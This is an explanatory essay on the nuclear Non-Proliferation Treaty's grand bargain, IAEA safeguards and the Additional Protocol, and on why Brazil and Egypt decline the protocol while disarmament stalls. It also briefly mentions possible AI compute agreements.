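# Why non-nuclear states refuse new nonproliferation obligations while disarmament stalls, and whether the Global South would do the same over AI

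## What were non-nuclear states promised, and what were they later asked to accept?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are "nuclear-weapon states" under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties are "non-nuclear-weapon states" and have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations towards disarmament.

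Since the 1990s the nuclear-weapon states and their allies have asked other states to accept more obligations, chiefly stricter inspections and tighter export rules. Most states have agreed to the inspections, but a few with significant nuclear activities, most notably Brazil and Egypt, have refused. They and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, point to the nuclear powers' unkept promise to disarm. The dispute now also matters for AI, because agreements on advanced AI could require developing countries to accept checks on their chips and data centres in return for later benefits that might never arrive.

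### The exchange in the treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the exchange in four of its eleven articles. Article II commits each non-nuclear-weapon state "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons". Article III requires it to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its nuclear material. Article III also allows exporters to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to these states only if safeguards will cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states, has since added its own rules.

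Articles IV and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contain the main promises to non-nuclear states. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament.

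The inspection duty in Article III is more precise than the disarmament duty in Article VI. Under Article III, a state joining at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating its inspection agreement and eighteen months after that to bring it into force. Article VI requires states to "pursue negotiations" rather than to disarm, and sets no deadline beyond "an early date". In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read it more strictly, as a duty to bring those negotiations to a conclusion as well. No clause makes inspections conditional on disarmament, though Article III does require safeguards to respect the right to civilian nuclear energy in Article IV.

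The link between nonproliferation and disarmament is political. Diplomats call it the grand bargain. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described it in the usual terms in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), saying that other states forgo nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. A government that invokes the bargain is appealing to what the parties understood in 1968, since no sentence in the treaty suspends that government's own duties if disarmament stalls.

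### What inspectors could check before 1991

The inspection agreement that Article III requires is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's model for it, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), works much like a financial audit. The state divides its nuclear facilities into "material balance areas" and records what enters each one, what leaves, what the facility produces and what it loses. It reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the reports, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras. For each area and period the IAEA then works out a remainder:

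material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If the remainder is too large to be measurement error, someone may have diverted material. The aim is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", so that the risk of early discovery deters governments from trying.

The drafters deliberately limited the audit. It excludes mining and ore processing, and the full procedures start only once material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must avoid undue interference in the state's nuclear industry.

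The more serious limit was in how the IAEA applied safeguards. It had the right and the obligation to make sure that they covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. But for two decades inspectors checked whether declarations were correct and did little to check whether they were complete, according to *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), an article in the verification journal Trust & Verify. The IAEA assumed that a secret programme would have to use declared material or facilities, and so would show up in the accounts. It also had no procedures or technology for finding a programme that used neither.

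Iraq showed that checking declared nuclear material was not enough to detect a secret programme. It was a party to the NPT with a safeguards agreement in force, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered nuclear facilities it had never declared. When a secret programme uses separate material and buildings, nothing is missing from the declared programme's accounts. A year later the IAEA found that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and hidden this from visiting inspectors, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) recounts.

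### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA responded with a reform plan called Programme 93+2, named for its planned start in 1993 and two-year length. Some of the experts working on it thought the existing agreements were enough, because they already allowed "special inspections" where a state's information was inadequate. Others wanted a standard set of reports and visits that would apply to every state, without a confrontation each time, and they prevailed. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency, approved a model text for an Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its existing agreement. Rockwood (2018) notes in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* that a state must accept all the protocol's measures or none.

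The protocol begins with an expanded declaration, in which the state reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and on every building at a nuclear site. It also reports its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA can compare the declaration with satellite images, trade data and its own samples to look for inconsistencies.

Inspectors can then visit under what the protocol calls "complementary access", either to confirm that a place holds no undeclared material or to settle a question about the declaration. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same site. They can take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium years after an experiment. The state may arrange "managed access" to protect commercial or security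 secrets during the visit.

For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol in force and there is enough evidence, the IAEA can conclude that *all* its nuclear material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force. Signing a protocol therefore doesn't prove that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. But a state that refuses one can't receive the broader conclusion, and in 2024 the IAEA could draw only the weaker conclusion for 31 states without a protocol.

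The burden on governments that accepted the protocol has been mostly administrative. Rockwood surveyed twenty of them, and they reported new legislation, extra staff and training, especially in the early years. Almost all also reported fewer IAEA inspections afterwards, and on balance they judged the benefits greater than the burden. Because these states had chosen to sign, the survey doesn't show what a government would lose if it had an enrichment plant it wanted to keep private.

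The nuclear-weapon states also have protocols, but theirs are much less demanding. According to the James Martin Center, the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance, and Russia's and China's give inspectors no physical access to any facility. The lighter terms make some sense, since these states are already known to have nuclear weapons, but they also mean that the states pressing hardest for universal adoption carry the least of the burden.

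### South Korea as a test

South Korea shows what the Additional Protocol can do in a country that was on good terms with inspectors. It had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1975. The IAEA asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003. The government refused both times, as it was entitled to do because these "transparency" visits were voluntary. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. Inspectors visited the centre in March but were not allowed to take samples, and officials still maintained that the laser programme had used no nuclear material.

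On 23 August 2004 South Korea submitted its first expanded declaration and disclosed enrichment experiments it had not reported before. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They made only about 200 milligrams, enriched on average to about 10 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but some of it reached 77 percent. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. The uranium came from about 154 kilograms of metal that the country had produced in the 1980s and never reported. The government said it had only just learned of the experiments. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute had worried about keeping them secret once the protocol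 was in force, and confessed to its ministry that June.

The protocol accounts for only some of the disclosures. Inspectors had already found traces of plutonium at a reactor site in Seoul in 1997, using environmental sampling under the older agreement. When they raised the matter in 1999, South Korea acknowledged no such work. It admitted to a 1982 plutonium experiment only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding. The older tools could therefore produce evidence, but the government could leave it unexplained for years. The confession about the laser work, however, followed two refusals, the protocol and a visit, a sequence that is hard to explain without the protocol. The Board, in a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), called the failures to report a matter of "serious concern" and said the case showed the protocol's "utility". It did not refer South Korea to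 the UN Security Council.

### What became of the disarmament promises

In 1995, while the IAEA was rebuilding its inspections, the non-nuclear states made a large concession by agreeing to make the NPT permanent. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or for good. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, describe the idea behind the deal as "permanence with accountability": the non-nuclear states gave up some of their leverage and wanted better ways to hold the nuclear five to their word.

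The treaty's parties made the promises in stages, at review conferences normally held every five years. The 1995 conference called for a ban on nuclear tests, a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons (the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need), and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 the parties agreed on "13 Practical Steps" towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a 64-point Action Plan. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, summarises both. The main disarmament promises have fared as follows.

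| Promise | Year | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban | 1995 | Kept: negotiators completed the treaty in 1996 |
| Bring the test ban into force | 2000, 2010 | Not kept: nine necessary ratifications are missing |
| Negotiate an end to fissile material production for weapons | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Not kept: no such treaty exists |
| Work towards a Middle East zone | 1995, 2010 | No zone exists |
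| Be more open about arsenals | 2000, 2010 | Partly kept: the US and UK published totals, but the UK and France now withhold theirs |
| Bring New START into force and discuss further US-Russian cuts | 2010 | In force from 2011; expired in February 2026 with no successor |
| Eliminate nuclear arsenals | 2000 | Not kept; the promise had no deadline |

The parties fully kept only one promise in the table, which was to finish writing a text. But the nuclear five are not to blame for every failure. The test ban lacks ratifications from several states, including India, Pakistan and Egypt as well as the United States, Russia and China. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, has for years blocked talks on fissile material. A Middle East zone would need Israel, which is also outside the NPT.

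The warhead count looks better for the nuclear powers, at least at first. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s and, by SIPRI's estimate, 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. Nuclear-weapon states cite this decline as evidence of progress. In 2021, for instance, when the United States disclosed a stockpile of 3,750 warheads, the State Department compared it with the 1967 peak of 31,255. On this argument, Article VI has been working, though slowly, and those who complain of a broken promise have ignored most of what happened after the Cold War.

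Critics point to recent trends in nuclear arsenals. The global total of warheads fell slightly in 2025, but only because Russia and the United States kept dismantling retired ones. The number available for military use rose by roughly 130, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other state, and in March 2026 France's president ordered an increase in its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, observes that for the first time since 1972 no agreed limits bind the two largest arsenals, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. He concludes that none of the five nuclear-armed states in the NPT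 can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. A month before he wrote, the third NPT review conference in a row had ended without an agreed document.

The two sides partly judge progress by different measures. Article VI requires negotiation, but the number of weapons can fall without it when states retire old ones they no longer want. The United States and Russia did negotiate cuts from the late 1980s until New START, so the nuclear powers' defence is credible for those years, but much less so for 2026. Russia has offered to observe New START's expired limits for another year, and Washington has proposed five-sided talks on "strategic stability", but neither is a negotiation on reducing weapons.

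### Refusing a new duty and breaking an old one

Linkage here means accepting a new obligation only after another party has carried out an earlier promise. The new obligation is usually the Additional Protocol, and the earlier promise is Article VI. Linkage became more attractive after the treaty became permanent in 1995. Before then, the non-nuclear states could hint that the treaty might lapse. Afterwards, unless they left the treaty, they could withhold only their consent to new obligations.

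The *Trust & Verify* article argues that the protocol only spells out a duty non-nuclear states already had. They agreed in Article III to accept "the Agency's safeguards system" on all their material, the article says, and that system was always going to evolve. It adds that by 2011 almost 90 percent of those with significant nuclear activities had signed a protocol. If that is right, a government that refuses the protocol is going back on its word.

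This is a good argument that states *ought* to sign, but a weaker one that they are already obliged to. When the Board negotiated the model text, some participants described adoption as voluntary, and Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in that period, agreed. The 2010 review conference called it each state's "sovereign decision". The IAEA explained in a booklet on the reforms that some of the new measures "required additional legal authority", which suggests that not every state had granted that authority in 1970. Safeguards also rest on consent more generally. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, writes that even joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept safeguards, because the state must also conclude an agreement.

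If a state violates its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can report it to the Security Council, but no such procedure exists for declining a protocol. Iraq and South Korea both broke duties they had accepted. South Korea hid experiments it was bound to report while it was signing up to the stricter regime. A holdout, meaning a state with significant nuclear activities and no protocol in force, may be complying fully with its safeguards agreement, though some are not. North Korea, for example, has no protocol and a long record of violations. Refusing a protocol is lawful in itself, but it leaves the IAEA unable to say whether the country has nuclear material or activities that its government hasn't declared.

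## Why has Brazil refused the Additional Protocol?

Brazil enriches uranium, is building a nuclear-powered submarine and has no Additional Protocol. Since 2008 its governments have said that the nuclear powers must disarm further before Brazil accepts stricter inspections. They have also given reasons unrelated to disarmament, including that Brazil already has a second set of inspectors from ABACC, an agency it shares with Argentina.

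### How Brazil has worded its refusal

Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998, after thirty years outside it. Its Congress approved the decision on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would end the arms race and eliminate their weapons, according to Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference. This understanding was written into a Brazilian decree as an expectation and did not suspend any of Brazil's duties.

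Ten years later, the government turned the expectation into a condition. In the National Defence Strategy of December 2008, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government declared that Brazil would not accept additions to the NPT that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. This is explicit linkage, although the government did not define progress. The condition first appeared in a plan for building up Brazil's own capabilities. In the sentence before it, the government promised to keep open Brazil's routes to developing nuclear technology, and elsewhere it named nuclear, space and cyber as the three sectors most important to national defence.

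In its report to the 2015 review conference, Brazil used more than one version of the argument. It wrote that any new commitment "must be considered in the light of the Treaty's overall implementation", and especially of disarmament. That is looser than the 2008 wording, since a government can consider the nuclear powers' record and still sign. Twelve paragraphs later, Brazil repeated the stricter version, that it would accept more safeguards "only after the nuclear-weapon States have advanced" in disarming.

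A second report of the same date, Brazil's *National implementation of the action plan of the 2010 Review Conference* (2015), set a much stricter condition, that all states should apply protocols "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". Brazil took the phrase from Action 30 of the 2010 Action Plan, which mainly concerns safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states. But Action 28 encourages every state to conclude a protocol "as soon as possible", and Brazil answered only that concluding one was a sovereign decision. Because the other report had asked only for some progress, a nuclear-weapon state that wanted to meet Brazil's condition would not have known which one applied.

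In the second report, Brazil complained that the nuclear-weapon states had taken "insignificant, if any, steps" to open more of their own civilian facilities to inspectors while asking for ever more from everyone else. It also argued that Article III requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so nobody can demand the protocol retroactively.

The legal point has since become more prominent. In a working paper on its submarine, Brazil (2022) called the protocol "a voluntary, sovereign decision" and defended its existing inspections without mentioning disarmament. The paper was about safeguards, so the omission proves little by itself, but the paper shows that Brazil can make its case without Article VI. The president at the time was also Jair Bolsonaro, a right-winger who shared few of Lula's foreign-policy views.

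Brazil, again under Lula, returned to disarmament in its 5 May statement to the review conference (Brazil 2026). It said that nonproliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from the nuclear powers' obligations. It again described additional protocols as voluntary, and added that no one may make them a condition for exercising treaty rights. It did not promise in the statement to sign one if disarmament advanced.

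The change in wording matters because it affects how the nuclear powers can respond. They could in principle meet a condition if Brazil specified one, and they could answer a complaint by improving their record, though with no assurance of anything in return. They can do nothing to address the legal point, because Brazil could decline a voluntary agreement even in a world without nuclear weapons. The legal point also fits better with Brazil's other positions. On the same day in May, speaking about civilian nuclear energy, Brazil (2026) called its rights under Article IV "neither conditional nor derivative". A government that objects to conditions on its own rights may prefer to call the protocol optional rather than bargain over it.

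### A latecomer with its own technology

Brazil distrusted nuclear rules before it joined the NPT. According to the encyclopedia article *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, the military government that ruled when the treaty opened for signature refused to join, and its diplomats accused the superpowers of using security as a pretext to deny advanced technology to developing countries. Later events gave the accusation some support. Kassenova (2016) recounts in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* that the United States pressed suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s to limit their nuclear cooperation with other countries.

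Brazil could not buy enrichment technology, so it developed its own centrifuges. It began enriching uranium with them in 1987 at Aramar, a navy site in São Paulo state, before international inspectors covered the work. Silva and Kawaguti (2026), in *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*, write that Brazil also had a secret project to build an atomic bomb, which ended with the constitution of 1988. The government maintains that it never developed nuclear weapons. Both accounts can be true if the project stopped before it produced a bomb, but this history gives outsiders a reason to want more than an audit of declared material. It also explains why the navy values a technology it acquired despite foreign opposition.

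By the time Brazil finally joined the NPT, it had banned nuclear weapons in its constitution and opened its facilities to inspectors. The IAEA's Board had approved the model protocol only a year earlier, so Brazilian officials who saw joining the treaty as a major concession were asked for another almost at once. Campaigning for president in 2002, Lula complained that the NPT asked Brazil to put down its weapons and keep a slingshot while others pointed cannons at it.

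Resentment of this kind probably made Brazil's government less willing to accept the protocol, but late membership can't explain the refusal by itself. South Africa also joined the NPT late, in 1991, after building and dismantling nuclear weapons, and it has had a protocol in force since 2002.

Autonomy and status have been more lasting motives. Brazil's two power reactors supply only about 2 percent of its electricity (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Brazil*), so energy needs alone don't explain its work on enrichment. Politicians defend the programme mainly as a matter of sovereignty. On a visit to Aramar in August 2026, Lula said that speeches do not make a country sovereign and that Brazil must have the strength to say no, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Correia, 2026, *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros*). The navy's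 nuclear programme leads Brazilian military spending (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera gasto militar brasileiro*), and the navy says the money went towards mastering the fuel cycle.

During the 2026 election campaign, presidential candidate Renan Santos went further and called for a Brazilian bomb. Santos did not speak for the government, and the constitution forbids nuclear weapons. But Silva and Kawaguti note that the idea of a bomb has survived in military circles since the 1990s.

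### What ABACC's inspectors check

Brazil's most practical argument is that its nuclear facilities are already inspected enough. Brazil and Argentina set up ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in July 1991 to end suspicion between their nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which serves as the comprehensive safeguards agreement for both countries, so the IAEA inspects the same facilities too.

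Safeguards cover Brazil's declared facilities thoroughly. In 2015 the IAEA and the Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC had 25 Brazilian nuclear facilities under safeguards, including an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites, and carried out about 60 inspections a year. Brazil says that its navy's nuclear facilities are the only military ones in the world under IAEA safeguards. Argentina, as a neighbour and former rival, also has good reason to look carefully, and its inspectors know the technology.

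But both agencies audit the same declared material, so the second agency makes the accounts harder to falsify but doesn't close the gap that Iraq exposed. ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) itself describes the protocol as a way to conclude that a state has no undeclared material or activities. The protocol would change the following for Brazil.

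| Question for inspectors | ABACC and the IAEA now | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Is declared material still in peaceful use? | Both agencies check | Both agencies could still check |
| Who makes centrifuge parts, and on what scale? | Brazil has no general duty to report this | Brazil would declare the workshops |
| What fuel-cycle research uses no nuclear material? | Brazil has no general duty to report this | Brazil would declare it |
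| What is in a building at a nuclear site that holds no declared material? | The IAEA would normally need a special inspection | Inspectors could visit at short notice, under managed access |
| What can the IAEA conclude? | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | All material did, if the evidence is sufficient |

Brazil is right that ABACC goes beyond what the NPT requires, but its argument that ABACC can substitute for the protocol is weaker. The European Union also has a regional inspectorate, Euratom, which has checked nuclear material in member states since long before the protocol existed. The EU's non-nuclear members accepted the protocol anyway, and Euratom kept working with the IAEA. Kassenova suggests that ABACC's members could similarly give it authority to verify the absence of undeclared activities. That would address the fear of losing a system that Brazil and Argentina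 both value, but it would also require Brazil to disclose much of what it now withholds.

ABACC has nevertheless been useful to Brazil as a diplomatic argument. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, it accepted membership of a regional arrangement like this in place of a protocol, at least for now.

### Centrifuge secrets and the dispute at Resende

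Brazil had clashed with inspectors over secrecy four years before the defence strategy. In early 2004 it was preparing to open an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, with centrifuges designed by the navy. When IAEA inspectors visited, they found panels hiding the centrifuges, and Brazilian officials refused to remove them. The officials said they were protecting a valuable design from industrial espionage. Some foreign experts suspected that the centrifuges resembled European ones and that Brazil wanted to hide where the design had come from.

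The inspectors wanted to see how the centrifuges were connected. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter uranium-235 begins to separate from the rest. One machine separates only a little, so operators pipe many together in a chain called a cascade. They could use machines meant for reactor fuel to make uranium for weapons by rearranging the pipes and feeding material through again. Inspectors can weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves, but they also want to check that nobody has changed the connections.

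In November 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would see the pipes, valves and connections but not the centrifuges, and the enrichment plant opened in 2006. Brazil's objection concerned access to equipment, and a technical compromise resolved it without any nuclear power having to disarm.

The dispute shows that Brazil had a strong interest in secrecy before its government announced the disarmament condition, though it isn't direct evidence about the protocol because it arose under Brazil's existing safeguards agreement. Brazil expressed the same interest in 2015, when it restated the condition and, in the next paragraph, claimed the right to protect "proprietary and commercial information" about its enrichment technology.

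The protocol would let Brazil keep some of those panels under managed access. It would give less protection to the workshops that make centrifuge parts and to research that uses no uranium, because Brazil would have to declare both. Brazil can now largely keep these from inspectors, and a competitor or foreign government would learn a good deal from them about how far the programme has advanced. If secrecy is the obstacle, Brazil is more likely to be protecting the workshops and research than the centrifuge hall at Resende.

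### The submarine and its special procedures

The navy is developing this technology mainly for a submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*. Brazil justifies the submarine by pointing to its long coastline, the offshore fields that produce about 85 percent of its oil, and the sea routes that carry 95 percent of its foreign trade. The submarine will carry conventional weapons, and its reactor will use low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment.

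The NPT does not forbid non-nuclear states from powering submarines with uranium, but inspectors can't visit a vessel on patrol, and detailed measurements of its fuel could reveal how the reactor performs. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore allows "special procedures" while nuclear material is used for propulsion, in a submarine or in a prototype reactor on land. Ordinary safeguards resume when Brazil removes the spent fuel and puts it in long-term storage.

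No non-nuclear state has yet operated such a submarine, so Brazil and the IAEA have to work out the procedures for the first time. According to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted talks, and submitted its proposal in May 2022. The IAEA presented its own concept that autumn, after visiting the facilities. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype reactor, and the two agencies tested a way of checking the building against that design without revealing its secrets. The IAEA also asked France, which has helped with the submarine since 2008, what it was providing. France replied that the cooperation concerned the conventional parts of the vessel.

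In November 2025 Japan told the IAEA's Board that the talks had accelerated (Japan, 2025). It also called the protocol, together with a comprehensive agreement, the "current verification standard", a description Brazil rejects. In May 2026 Brazil said that consultations to develop the procedures were continuing. Once the parties agree on an arrangement, the Director General will send it to the Board for action.

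Funding shortfalls have delayed Brazil's nuclear submarine, which makes agreeing on its safeguards procedures less urgent. In August 2025, when the navy signed new contracts with a French shipbuilder, it expected delivery from 2034, according to Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group*. Delivery is now expected in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). The land-based prototype will need safeguards procedures sooner than the submarine.

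Critics worry about what happens to the fuel in the meantime. An analysis in InDepthNews describes the talks as negotiations over "the non-application of safeguards", and warns that Brazil's terms, and Australia's, will set precedents for other countries. Brazil replies that the IAEA will still be able to conclude that nobody has diverted the material. That depends on procedures that do not exist yet. If they leave inspectors with less information about the fuel, the IAEA will have a greater need for the protocol's other tools, such as access to undeclared buildings.

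Brazil insists that the submarine neither depends on a protocol nor obliges it to sign one, which seems legally correct. But the submarine doesn't prevent Brazil from signing either. Australia plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines and has had a protocol since 1997. Unlike Brazil, however, Australia has no enrichment programme to declare and will receive its reactors sealed and fuelled from its allies. Brazil is designing the reactor and making the fuel itself, so a protocol would expose far more of its work. The submarine therefore matters mainly because it gives the navy so much to protect.

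### Argentina's position

Argentina shares Brazil's inspection system and has also declined the protocol, but it has less to lose by signing. It exports research reactors and other nuclear technology, and a protocol would reassure its customers. After Mauricio Macri became president in late 2015, his key advisers concluded that signing was in the country's interest, according to Kassenova. A group of Argentine academics and security specialists publicly objected that acting alone would end the safeguards system built with Brazil. Macri left office in 2019 without a protocol in force.

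Kassenova found that Argentina would much prefer to decide jointly with Brazil, though she did not rule out that Argentina might sign first. This gives Brazil something close to a veto, as long as Argentina values the partnership more than the commercial benefit of signing.

In private, Argentine officials have sometimes sounded less relaxed about Brazil's nuclear programme. American diplomatic cables from 2009, later published by WikiLeaks, record foreign ministry officials expressing concern about its direction. The Americans who wrote the cables were lobbying for the protocol, and a few conversations do not establish Argentine policy. But they do suggest that ABACC has not removed every doubt, even in Argentina, whose inspectors visit Brazil's facilities.

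President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, has aligned Argentina closely with Washington, which might have made it easier for the country to change its position on the protocol. A year into his presidency, Argentina still had no protocol in force. If Argentina signed alone, Brazil would be the only ABACC member that had refused, and it could no longer argue that the protocol threatens a system both partners want to keep as it is.

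### Principle or interest?

Kassenova, who spent two months in Brazil studying its nuclear policy and corresponded with its officials, concluded that Brazil and Argentina were both less concerned about slow disarmament than about rich countries' nonproliferation goals restricting their access to technology. This is one expert's judgement from 2016, but Brazil's behaviour supports it.

Brazil has accepted other obligations without waiting for disarmament. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996, ratified the nuclear test ban in 1998 and, between 2015 and 2022, became a party to stricter rules on protecting nuclear material from theft. The test ban and the security rules apply to nuclear-armed states as well, whereas the full protocol falls only on states without nuclear weapons. This suggests that Brazil objects to unequal duties more than to new ones. That objection does not explain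 why Brazil joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which many developing countries regard as discriminatory, though one reason may be that members help write its rules.

Brazil also objected to the state-level concept, which the IAEA was promoting in 2012. Under this approach, the agency judges a country as a whole from all available information instead of facility by facility. Brazil feared that the agency would use it to obtain the information required by the protocol from states that had never signed it. By 2014 the IAEA had promised that the concept would create no new obligations and would not replace the protocol. Kassenova reports that this met Brazil's main concerns. Brazil wanted a limit on what inspectors could ask for, and once it had one, it did not hold out for progress on disarmament.

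Other countries that share Brazil's grievance over disarmament have signed the Additional Protocol. Brazil belongs to the New Agenda Coalition, six states that campaign together for disarmament. Four of them (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have protocols in force, while Brazil and Egypt do not. None of the four had an enrichment programme comparable to Brazil's when it signed.

The disarmament argument can still be sincere. Brazil has raised it since 1998, under governments of the left and the right. It also points out that, unlike many of the states pressing it to sign, it has no ally whose nuclear weapons protect it. And it has seen the United States help India, which never joined the NPT, gain access to nuclear trade even though India's protocol gives inspectors no complementary access. Brazilian diplomats could sincerely resent all this even if the navy only wanted to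 keep its workshops closed. Brazil probably accepts the diplomatic friction of refusing in order to protect its centrifuges and submarine, and the grievance makes refusal respectable and popular.

Internal records from before 2008 would be the best evidence of Brazil's motives if they showed whether the navy or the foreign ministry first objected to the protocol, and why. Brazil could also settle part of the question by saying how much disarmament would be enough. It did not say this after New START entered into force in 2011, although the American and Russian cuts were the kind of progress its strategy seemed to require. Another refusal after a new treaty with deep reductions would make the disarmament condition look like a pretext. If Brazil signed soon after agreeing on procedures that protected its submarine's secrets, with disarmament still stalled, secrecy would look like the main obstacle.

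## Why has Egypt refused the Additional Protocol?

Egypt's refusal of the Additional Protocol has more to do with Israel than with the five nuclear-weapon states. Egyptian governments have said that they will take on no further nuclear obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. They also complain about slow disarmament but, unlike Brazil in 2008, they haven't made disarmament a condition of signing. Egypt also has less nuclear technology to protect than Brazil. It has research reactors and laboratories but no enrichment plant, and Russia is building Egypt's first nuclear power station.

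### How Egypt has worded its refusal

In 2007 the deputy foreign minister, Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy, said in a speech given in Cairo on his minister's behalf that Egypt would not sign the protocol "since it's a voluntary thing", according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*. He added that Egypt would not accept "any additional commitment" while Israel chose to stay out of the NPT. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt won't sign UN nuclear watchdog protocols* reports that he also complained that some countries were trying to make the protocol a condition of receiving nuclear technology, and that fuel exporters wanted Egypt to promise not to enrich uranium. Neither article reports him asking the United States or Russia to disarm first.

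Egypt now relies more on the legal argument, much as Brazil does. Its latest position is in the Permanent Mission of Egypt to the United Nations' *بيان وفد جمهورية مصر العربية* (2026), a 4 May statement to the review conference's committee on safeguards. Egypt argued that the NPT requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and that making the voluntary protocol compulsory would violate the treaty. It also argued that this would put extra burdens on states that had kept their promises, while states outside the treaty carried none. Egypt called on Israel to join the treaty at once and without conditions, but it did not offer to sign a protocol if Israel did.

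In the same statement, Egypt complained that disarmament had stalled, but it described the failure to bring every state into the treaty as the main challenge facing nonproliferation. Egypt was harsher about the nuclear powers in its statement on disarmament. There, its UN mission called disarmament an explicit duty and rejected any attempt to attach conditions to it. Egypt can reject those conditions and still attach its own to the protocol without contradicting itself, because the nuclear powers accepted Article VI and Egypt never accepted the protocol.

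### Why Israel comes first

Most experts believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, though its government neither confirms nor denies it. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, because it wanted Israel to join too. The fullest Egyptian account of what followed is Fahmy and Elbahtimy's *Oral History Interview with Nabil Fahmy* (2017). Fahmy was political adviser to the foreign minister in the 1990s, took part in the 1995 negotiations and later became foreign minister. He says Egypt ratified on the understanding that the Americans would bring Israel into the treaty.

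Fahmy recalls that around 1995 the Egyptians raised Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Richard Perle, a former American defence official. Perle asked why Israel should join when Egypt already had. Fahmy thought this a poor argument but an honest one. Perle's argument is also the best reason for Egypt to be wary of the protocol now. If a foreign government suggests signing it as a gesture of goodwill, Egyptian diplomats can reply that Egypt made a much larger gesture by ratifying the treaty in 1981 and got nothing in return.

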